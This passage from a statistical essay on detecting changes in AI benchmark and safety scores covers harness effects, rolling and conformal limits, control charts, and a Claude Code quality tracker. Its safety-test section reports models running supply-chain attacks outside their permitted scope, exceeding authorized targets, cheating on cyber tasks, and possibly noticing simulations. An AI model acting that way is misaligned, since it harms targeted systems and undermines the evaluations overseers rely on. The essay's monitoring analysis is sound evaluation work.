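A score can also move because the evaluator changed the harness or the questions. The largest recent example is GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

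The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard score compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter score measures a model with the features its developer built for it.

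An evaluator who applied limits from one harness to scores from the other would flag an unchanged model. With the Standard harness, Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and their two-SD limits are about 10 and 79 percent. With the other harness, all six scores are above 96 percent, so they would all be flagged.

The press has already made this kind of mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra improved greatly on either comparison, but more than a third of the apparent 92-point gain came from the harness.

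A developer can measure the effect of the harness by holding the model fixed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports such a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

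Changes to the questions can be just as disruptive. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take humans at least 8 hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. With the same four earlier models as the baseline, GPT-5 narrowly passes on the old tasks, where the two-SD limit is 141 minutes, but is flagged on the new ones, where the limit is 175.

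The remedy is to run old models on the new test, which METR did for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the software. METR also changed harnesses, and tested the effect by running five models through both on the old tasks. The horizons in the new harness were between 0.65 and 1.34 times those in the old one, so no single correction factor would have made the old scores comparable. Part of the spread was probably noise, because three models tested on the new tasks scored almost the same in both harnesses.

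### What a steady average can hide

A new model version can behave very differently on individual questions even when the test stays the same and the average barely moves. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small open models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, from 37.0 to 38.6 percent, and 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, from 44.9 to 47.7 percent. No sensible rule would flag gains this small.

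Cacioli used the reliable change index to find questions on which a model's performance had changed. Clinical psychologists use this index to check whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. It is the change in score divided by the standard error of that change, with a cutoff of 1.96, so it is a form of the two-SD rule. By this measure, Llama 3.1 improved on 11.0 percent of the questions and got worse on 10.3 percent. Qwen 3 improved on 15.3 percent and got worse on 12.7 percent.

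These percentages are probably too high. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions in each pair, and it was very small because there were many questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. So a change of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions answer a question correctly half the time, they will differ by at least that much about 50 percent of the time by chance.

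Chance cannot explain most of the larger shifts. Between the Llama versions, about 300 questions moved by at least four answers in ten. Chance could account for at most about 110 such shifts among the 952 questions that did not score zero or ten out of ten with both versions. For Qwen, about 470 questions moved that far, and chance could account for at most about 75. So the two averages hide large movements in both directions, at least for models of this size.

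Some of the change in scores depends on the subject. Llama 3.1's scores fell in physics and rose in law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3's fell in law and rose in the other three. An evaluator could look for such losses by keeping a baseline for each subject, but the extra checks would produce more false flags.

Testing each question only once is a poor substitute for testing it repeatedly. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with a single run in which each model gave its most likely answer. The single run missed 42 percent of the changes that the index had found. Of the 329 questions that changed in the single run, 83 (25 percent) had not changed according to the index. Those 83 were only about 5 percent of all unchanged questions, not the 25 percent given in the abstract.

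### Jumps in safety tests

Some safety scores jump between model versions. In September 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a simulation that tests whether models attack software outside the scope they were given. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs with a completed attack for three successive OpenAI models: zero for GPT-5.5, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

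With the first two scores as a baseline, the mean is 3.2, the SD is 4.5, and the two-SD limit is 12.1 percent, so Astra is flagged. The 95 percent prediction limit based on the same two scores is about 72 percent, so Astra is not flagged. Neither result is much use, because two scores give almost no information about how much models usually vary. Astra's jump to 29 percent deserves attention whatever the limit is.

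Comparing the two latest models directly is more informative. Their percentages are consistent with 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, the difference would be about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. AISI tested the models with protective filters off and warned that they might behave differently because they had noticed signs of a simulation. If one model noticed such signs more often than the other, that could explain part of the difference.

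Another test of similar behaviour shows the opposite trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models went beyond an authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after a security incident, and a developer that has studied one failure may fix it without fixing similar ones. A flag on either score therefore applies only to that test, not to a model's general tendency to exceed its limits.

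A third measure hardly changed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs on AISI's cybersecurity tasks in which three OpenAI models cheated: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The SD of these rates is 1.4 points, and the standard error of the GPT-5.4 rate, from 475 runs, is 1.6 points. If the other two models had a similar number of runs, the rates are compatible with no change between versions. So the assumption of a stable distribution may hold for one safety score but fail for another from the same models.

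The most abrupt change came in December 2026, on AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Success rates of 0%, 100% and 100% have a mean of 67% and an SD of 58 percentage points, so the limits are about −49% and 182%. These limits can't flag any result, even a return to zero, because a success rate must fall between 0% and 100%.

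A success rate of 100 percent also can't show further improvement. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model was nearly three times as fast with the same score. AISI plans to correct a setup error that gave the models a better starting position than intended. Scores on the corrected version will need a new baseline.

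### How two regimes imitate a heavy tail

A jump in scores can also mislead an evaluator about the shape of the distribution. Suppose scores follow a normal curve with SD σ until some release, then follow the same curve shifted up by δ. If a share w of the baseline comes from after the jump, and q stands for w(1 − w), the pooled variance is σ² + qδ² and the kurtosis is

3 + q(1 − 6q)δ⁴/(σ² + qδ²)².

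The formula gives more than 3, the value for a normal distribution, when q is below 1/6, that is, when less than about 21 percent of the scores come from one side of the jump. The pool then looks heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, although both parts are normal. When the split is closer to even, the pool looks lighter-tailed. The table shows a jump of five SDs.

| Share of baseline after the jump | Kurtosis | Ordinary new scores flagged |
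|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 5.4 | 81% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 32% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.2% |

The last column applies the two-SD rule to new models at the higher level, assuming the evaluator knows the pooled mean and SD. The rule flags fewer of these models as post-jump scores accumulate, even though the models themselves don't change. Once half the pooled scores come from after the jump, the rule flags a model that drops back to the old level as rarely as one that stays at the new level.

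Pooling scores with different spreads makes the pool look heavy-tailed, whatever the proportions. Suppose half the scores come from short tests with an SD of 6 points and half come from long tests with an SD of 2, all around the same mean. The pooled kurtosis is 4.9, and 1.3 percent of scores, all from short tests, are flagged for lying more than three pooled SDs from the mean. That is five times the rate for a normal distribution and about the same as for a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

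Steady growth has a similar effect. If scores double at a steady rate, there are as many between 10 and 20 as between 100 and 200, so a histogram of the pooled scores follows a power law, with density proportional to 1/x. An evaluator who applied extreme value methods to these scores would be fitting a tail produced by growth over time.

The evaluator can tell the cases apart by subtracting the trend, or each regime's own mean, and looking at the tail again. AISI's account of an incident during its own testing gives enough detail to try this on a small scale. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was among the remaining 44. The pooled rate of 8 percent doesn't describe any of the three groups, whose rates were 21, 3 and 0 percent.

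Separating the models explains only part of the clustering. If the 17 actions in the Mythos 5 runs had occurred independently at a constant rate, about 14 of the 43 runs would have contained at least one, but only 9 did. One out-of-scope action seems to have made another more likely in the same run, or some tasks may have led to more of them than others. A record can mix different regimes and also have real clustering within one of them, so an evaluator who finds the first still has to check for the second.

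## Which limits can follow a changing distribution?

If evaluators test a deployed model every day, control charts can catch a small but lasting fall in its scores within a few weeks. New releases arrive only a few times a year, which provides too few scores for any of the methods below, so prediction limits around a trend line are the better choice for them.

Limits for new releases have to move with the scores, because new releases usually score higher than old ones. A deployed model isn't supposed to change, so its limits should stay fixed. If they followed its scores downwards, they would hide the fault the evaluator is looking for.

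### Rolling windows

The simplest way to follow a changing distribution is to calculate the limits from only the last m scores. Choosing m involves a tradeoff, because a large m includes outdated scores and a small m leaves too few to estimate the limits well.

Suppose the expected score rises by d at each check, and the scores scatter around it with standard deviation σ. The average of the last m scores lags (m + 1)/2 steps behind the next expected score, and its sampling variance is σ²/m. Its mean squared error as a forecast is therefore

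σ²/m + d²(m + 1)²/4.

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The table shows the typical error when the expected score rises by a tenth of an SD per check.

| Scores in the window | Typical error of the average, in SDs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 1.56 |

The best window here has five or six scores, or about 27 if the drift is ten times slower. Five scores are far too few to estimate the spread. A conformal limit, which equals a past score chosen by its rank, needs at least 19 past scores for a 5 percent false-flag rate.

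For daily checks, the evaluator can avoid much of this conflict by estimating the level from a short window and the spread from a longer one. Slow drift hardly affects the differences between consecutive daily scores, so the evaluator can average their absolute values over months. For independent normal scores, that average divided by 1.128 estimates σ.

Shortening the window doesn't help with releases, where the drift is usually larger than the scatter. In the previous section's invented series, models gained 4 points per version, and the scatter around the trend could be as small as one point. With that scatter, even a window containing only the latest model has a mean 4 points, or four SDs, too low for the next one. An evaluator can remove that error by fitting a trend.

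### Weighted conformal limits

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses weights instead of a window with a fixed cutoff. The evaluator gives each past score a weight between 0 and 1, usually smaller for older scores, and gives the new score a weight of 1. To set an upper limit with 95 percent coverage, the evaluator sorts the past scores from lowest to highest and adds their weights in that order until the sum reaches 95 percent of the total weight, which includes the new score's weight. The past score at which this happens is the limit. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal limit.

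The evaluator has to choose the weights before seeing the scores. If the scores turn out to be exchangeable after all, the method keeps its full guaranteed coverage. If they are not, the coverage lost is at most

Σ wᵢ·Dᵢ/(1 + Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th past score and Dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when that score and the new one trade places. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

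If the scores are independent, Dᵢ is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th past score and the new score. An old score from a very different distribution therefore does little harm if its weight is small.

Suppose daily scores follow a normal curve whose mean rises by 0.01 SD each day, and the evaluator has 100 past scores. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 34 percentage points. If each day's weight is 0.97 times the next day's, the weighted average age of the scores falls from about 50 days to 28, and the bound falls to 20 points.

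Both figures are worst cases. With equal weights, the upper limit in this example would flag about 11 percent of ordinary new scores, so the actual loss is about 6 percentage points. The bound is more useful for comparing weighting schemes than for predicting a false-flag rate. An evaluator who knew every dᵢ would have little need for the bound.

Weights also can't fall too fast as scores get older. The limit is finite only if the new score holds no more than 5 percent of the total weight, so if the new score has weight 1, the past weights must add up to at least 19. If each weight is ρ times the next, their sum is always less than ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 19 when ρ is 0.95. The method therefore can't set a finite 5 percent limit when ρ is 0.95 or lower, however many past scores it has. When ρ is 0.97, it needs at least 30 past scores.

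Weighted conformal limits suit daily checks. When Barber and colleagues tested them on Australian electricity data, their coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target, while the coverage of ordinary conformal limits fell far below it over a long stretch.

Model releases are harder to handle because a new generation's scores may barely overlap with the old ones. Every dᵢ is then close to 1, and the bound guarantees almost no coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version that depends only on the residuals, the distances between scores and predictions. An evaluator could fit a trend to one set of models and apply weighted limits to the residuals of later ones. If progress stays on trend, those residuals may be nearly exchangeable even though the scores are not. Their weights must still add up to 19, so the evaluator needs at least 19 models in addition to those used to fit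 the trend.

### Adaptive conformal limits

Weighted limits depend on a guess about how fast the distribution is drifting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the limit after each check, depending on whether the last score fell outside it:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the false-flag rate the evaluator wants, and α(t) is the rate used to set the limit at check t. If α(t) is 0.03, the upper limit is the 97th percentile of the baseline. The error err(t) is 1 if the score falls outside the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the step size.

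When α and γ are both 0.05, an unflagged score raises α(t) by 0.0025, which tightens the limit slightly, while a flag lowers α(t) by 0.0475, which loosens the limit much more. The table shows five checks, with a flag at the third.

| Check | Rate used for the limit | Flag? | Rate for the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | No | 5.25% |
| 2 | 5.25% | No | 5.50% |
| 3 | 5.50% | Yes | 0.75% |
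| 4 | 0.75% | No | 1.00% |
| 5 | 1.00% | No | 1.25% |

If the fourth score had also crossed its limit, the rate would have dropped to −4 percent. The method sets an infinite limit when the rate is negative, so it could not have flagged any of the next 16 scores, however bad they were.

The same mechanism produces the long-run guarantee. Once α(t) is negative, no flag can occur and it has to rise, and once it exceeds 1, every score gets a flag and it has to fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T checks gives

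α(T + 1) = α(1) + γ·Σ(α − err(t)),

and rearranging shows that the share of flagged scores differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ).

This bound holds for any sequence of scores, including heavy-tailed ones. With α(1), α and γ all at 0.05, it equals 20/T. After 12 releases, the bound is 167 percentage points, so any flag rate satisfies it. After 365 daily checks, it is 5.5 points, so the flag rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10.5 percent.

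A smaller step makes the limits steadier but weakens the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. With a 5 percent target, that step gives a bound of 52 percentage points after 365 checks, and it takes about 19,100 checks to bring the bound below one point.

The paper also works out a simplified case without random noise, which shows how slowly the method recovers from a bad start. Suppose the scores have shifted so that the evaluator must set the limit for a nominal rate of 1 percent to get an actual false-flag rate of 5 percent. If the evaluator starts with a nominal rate of 5 percent, the actual rate is initially 3.8 points too high. Halving that excess takes about 14 checks with a step of 0.05 and about 144 with a step of 0.005. Fourteen checks take two weeks if the evaluator tests daily, but several years if testing happens only at each release.

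The main experiment used daily share prices, where data is plentiful. The limits for each day's volatility came from the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years. The experiment covered 12 stocks, and the paper shows four on which a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive limits performed well on all 12. On the four shown, coverage over two-year stretches differed from 90 percent by no more than chance would explain.

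This is the wrong guarantee for finding faults, though, because it covers how many scores are flagged, not which ones. Flagging every twentieth score without looking at any of them would satisfy it. The update also treats false and real flags the same way, so if a deployed model becomes permanently worse, the limit loosens until the flag rate returns to about 5 percent.

The method is better suited to producing calibrated forecasts than to monitoring. An evaluator who uses it for monitoring should watch α(t) as well as the flags, because if α(t) stays near zero for weeks, the scores are more extreme than the baseline predicts.

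### Control charts

Control charts are designed for a process that should stay the same. Factories have used them for about a century to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. To use one, the evaluator estimates a mean and SD from a period when the model was working properly, then keeps those values fixed.

The oldest kind of control chart, named after the American statistician Walter Shewhart, flags any single value beyond fixed limits, usually three SDs from the mean. The number of checks until a flag is called the run length. If each check has a false-flag rate of p and the checks are independent, the average run length without a fault is 1/p. For normal scores, that is 22 checks at two SDs and 370 at three. With daily checks, a two-SD limit therefore raises a false flag about every three weeks on average, and a three-SD limit about once a year. The three-SD chart still has a 24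 percent chance of raising a false flag within the first 100 checks.

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest score, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the mean falls by one SD and stays there, it takes 44 checks on average for a score to cross a three-SD limit. Two other charts detect such changes sooner by combining the latest score with earlier ones.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) blends each new score x(t) into a running average:

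z(t) = λ·x(t) + (1 − λ)·z(t − 1).

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. The SD of z eventually settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 0.38σ when λ is 0.25. Limits at three times this value lie 1.13σ from the mean. With normal scores, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 500 checks and detects a lasting fall of one SD after about 11 checks.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up shortfalls. With a baseline mean of μ, the version that watches for falls is

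S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + (μ − x(t))/σ − k),

and it raises a flag when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary scatter from building up, and evaluators usually set it to half the fall they want to detect. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, false alarms come about every 340 checks, and the chart finds a fall of one SD in about 8. A one-sided Shewhart limit with the same number of false alarms takes 25.

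The Shewhart chart detects large faults faster than the CUSUM. If a broken harness lowers the score by four SDs, a Shewhart chart with a three-SD limit catches it at the first check 84 percent of the time, while the CUSUM usually needs two checks. The evaluator can easily run both charts, but then has to accept the false alarms of both.

The CUSUM is also very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the evaluator estimates the mean from 16 days, the estimate has a standard error of a quarter of an SD. If that estimate is one standard error too high, the chart above raises a false alarm about once every 77 checks instead of once every 340.

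The AI Stupid Level tracker, described earlier, uses the Page–Hinkley test, a variant of the CUSUM. It measures each shortfall from the average to date, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate baseline period. But scores from after a fault lower that average. If a model works properly for ten days and then gets worse, after ten more days the average has dropped by half as much as the scores. If the allowance is also half the fall in scores, the running total then stops growing. The test may therefore never flag a fault that begins soon after the start of the record.

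None of these charts suits a series of releases. At four releases a year, eight checks take two years, and improvement in scores alone would keep triggering flags on any chart with a fixed mean.

### A tracker of coding agents

MarginLab's 50-task tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how hard it is to monitor a model even with daily tests. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change from the baseline needed for significance at the 5 percent level as 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for a month's 1,400. If 13.8 is right for 50 independent runs, the threshold should shrink with the square root of the number of runs, to 5.2 for a week and 2.6 for a month, so the published weekly and monthly thresholds look slightly too low.

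In January 2026, the tracker reported a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the past month. Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News argued about the drop at length, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. One commenter objected that the tracker seemed to allow for the uncertainty in only one of the two pass rates it compared.

The objection matters. Take the drop as a fall from 58 to 54 percent, with 655 runs behind the lower figure. If the true baseline is exactly 58 percent, the standard error is

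√(0.58 × 0.42/655) = 1.93 points,

and the fall is 2.07 standard errors, just enough for a flag. If the 58 percent also comes from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.58 × 0.42/655 + 0.54 × 0.46/655) = 2.74 points,

and the fall is only 1.46 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time. For a 4-point fall to reach two standard errors, the baseline would need about 11,700 runs, or nearly eight months of testing at 50 a day.

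The calculation treats each run as an independent draw of tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out of the comparison if the tracker repeats the same tasks. If those differences account for a third of the variance, as in Miller's illustration in the first section, the fall comes to 1.8 standard errors, closer to two but still below it.

One commenter asked why the chart began on 8 January, since a baseline that starts on a high point makes later scores look worse. Another suggested a correction for multiple comparisons. A daily test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm every 20 days on average, and the weekly and monthly tests add more.

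A member of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it on 28 January, but did not say that the fault had caused the drop. The fault probably explains only part of the drop. At 50 runs a day, those three days account for 150 of the 655 runs, so their pass rate would have had to fall by about 17 points to lower the overall rate by 4 points.

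A better-documented test came that spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms three changes that made the agent worse for some users:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, and it restored the old setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
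- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it on 20 April.

On 6 April, while the first two problems were still present, the Hacker News user StanAngeloff reported in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". This is one person's remark, but it would not be surprising if the tracker had missed the problems. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so an automated test that works straight through its tasks would probably never trigger it. Anthropic's own evaluations also did not reproduce the problems at first.

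The third change was too brief for a 50-task test to detect. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found that the length instruction had caused a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Suppose the tracker's pass rate fell by 3 points for four days, or 200 runs. Even if the baseline were known perfectly, the chance of a significant result would be about 14 percent. With 1,400 runs, the chance would rise to about 62 percent, but it would be only about 36 percent if the baseline were also estimated from 1,400 runs.

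Anthropic found the effect by comparing versions of the prompt directly. Direct comparison works much better than a chart when the evaluator knows what changed, because both versions can run on the same tasks at the same time. The company now plans to test every system prompt change on a broad set of evaluations and to release risky changes gradually. Outsiders usually don't know when something has changed, so they still need a chart.

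A CUSUM (cumulative sum) would detect a small, lasting fall in the tracker's scores sooner than a limit on single days. With 50 runs a day and a pass rate of 58 percent, the daily score has a standard error of 7 points. Each day, the evaluator would add the shortfall below 58 to a running total, subtract an allowance of 2 points, and reset the total to zero if it went negative. A threshold of about 43 points gives one false alarm a year and detects a lasting 4-point fall in about 19 days on average. A limit on single days with the same false-alarm rate takes about 73 days. Both figures assume independent runs and an accurate baseline.

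Ofir Press, a co-author of the benchmark SWE-bench, recommended in the Hacker News discussion that the tracker use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. Running 300 tasks five times each would cut the daily standard error from 7 points to about 1.3 or less, but it would take thirty times as many runs.

The baseline is also short-lived in qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, which always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the newest leading model. The results therefore reflect what users get, but a flag can't show whether the model or the harness changed.

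When a new model arrives, the evaluator has to pause the chart and build a new baseline, or an ordinary upgrade will distort every comparison. At 50 runs a day, a baseline with a standard error of 1.3 points takes four weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so building a baseline for Opus 4.6 would have taken up a good part of its time as the newest Opus model.

### Charts for heavy-tailed measurements

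Heavy tails are not much of a problem for a daily pass rate, because it averages bounded results. MarginLab also records running time, token use, cost and tool calls, which have no natural upper limit. A rise in any of these could reveal a fault before the pass rate falls, but a few runaway sessions could also dominate a day's total.

For such measurements, a three-SD chart can raise five to seven times as many false alarms as it would for normally distributed values, as an earlier section showed. With daily checks, that means a false alarm every eight to ten weeks instead of once a year.

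A different problem with a CUSUM is that one extreme value can trigger an alarm. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, a value 4.5 SDs from the mean in the monitored direction does this. If the values follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, such a value occurs about once in 455 checks, compared with about once in 300,000 for a normal distribution. These alarms add to those the chart raises when ordinary values accumulate.

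One remedy is to have the chart treat every value more than two SDs from the mean as exactly two SDs away. No single day can then add more than 1.5 to the total, so it takes at least three days to reach the threshold. This makes the chart slower to respond to a sudden, severe fault, but a separate Shewhart limit can cover that case. Taking logarithms first also helps with running times and costs.

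After either change, the standard thresholds no longer give the standard run lengths. The evaluator can find a new threshold with the bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the baseline values to create artificial histories in which nothing has changed. The evaluator runs the chart on thousands of these histories and chooses the threshold that gives one false alarm a year. If neighbouring days tend to be alike, the evaluator should draw blocks of consecutive days, because drawing single days would break up naturally occurring runs of bad days.

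The bootstrap can't produce values more extreme than those in the baseline. A 30-day baseline has a 74 percent chance of containing no value from the top 1 percent of its distribution, so a threshold based on raw values will often be too low. Capping largely solves this problem, because the threshold then depends on how often values reach the cap, not on how far they exceed it.
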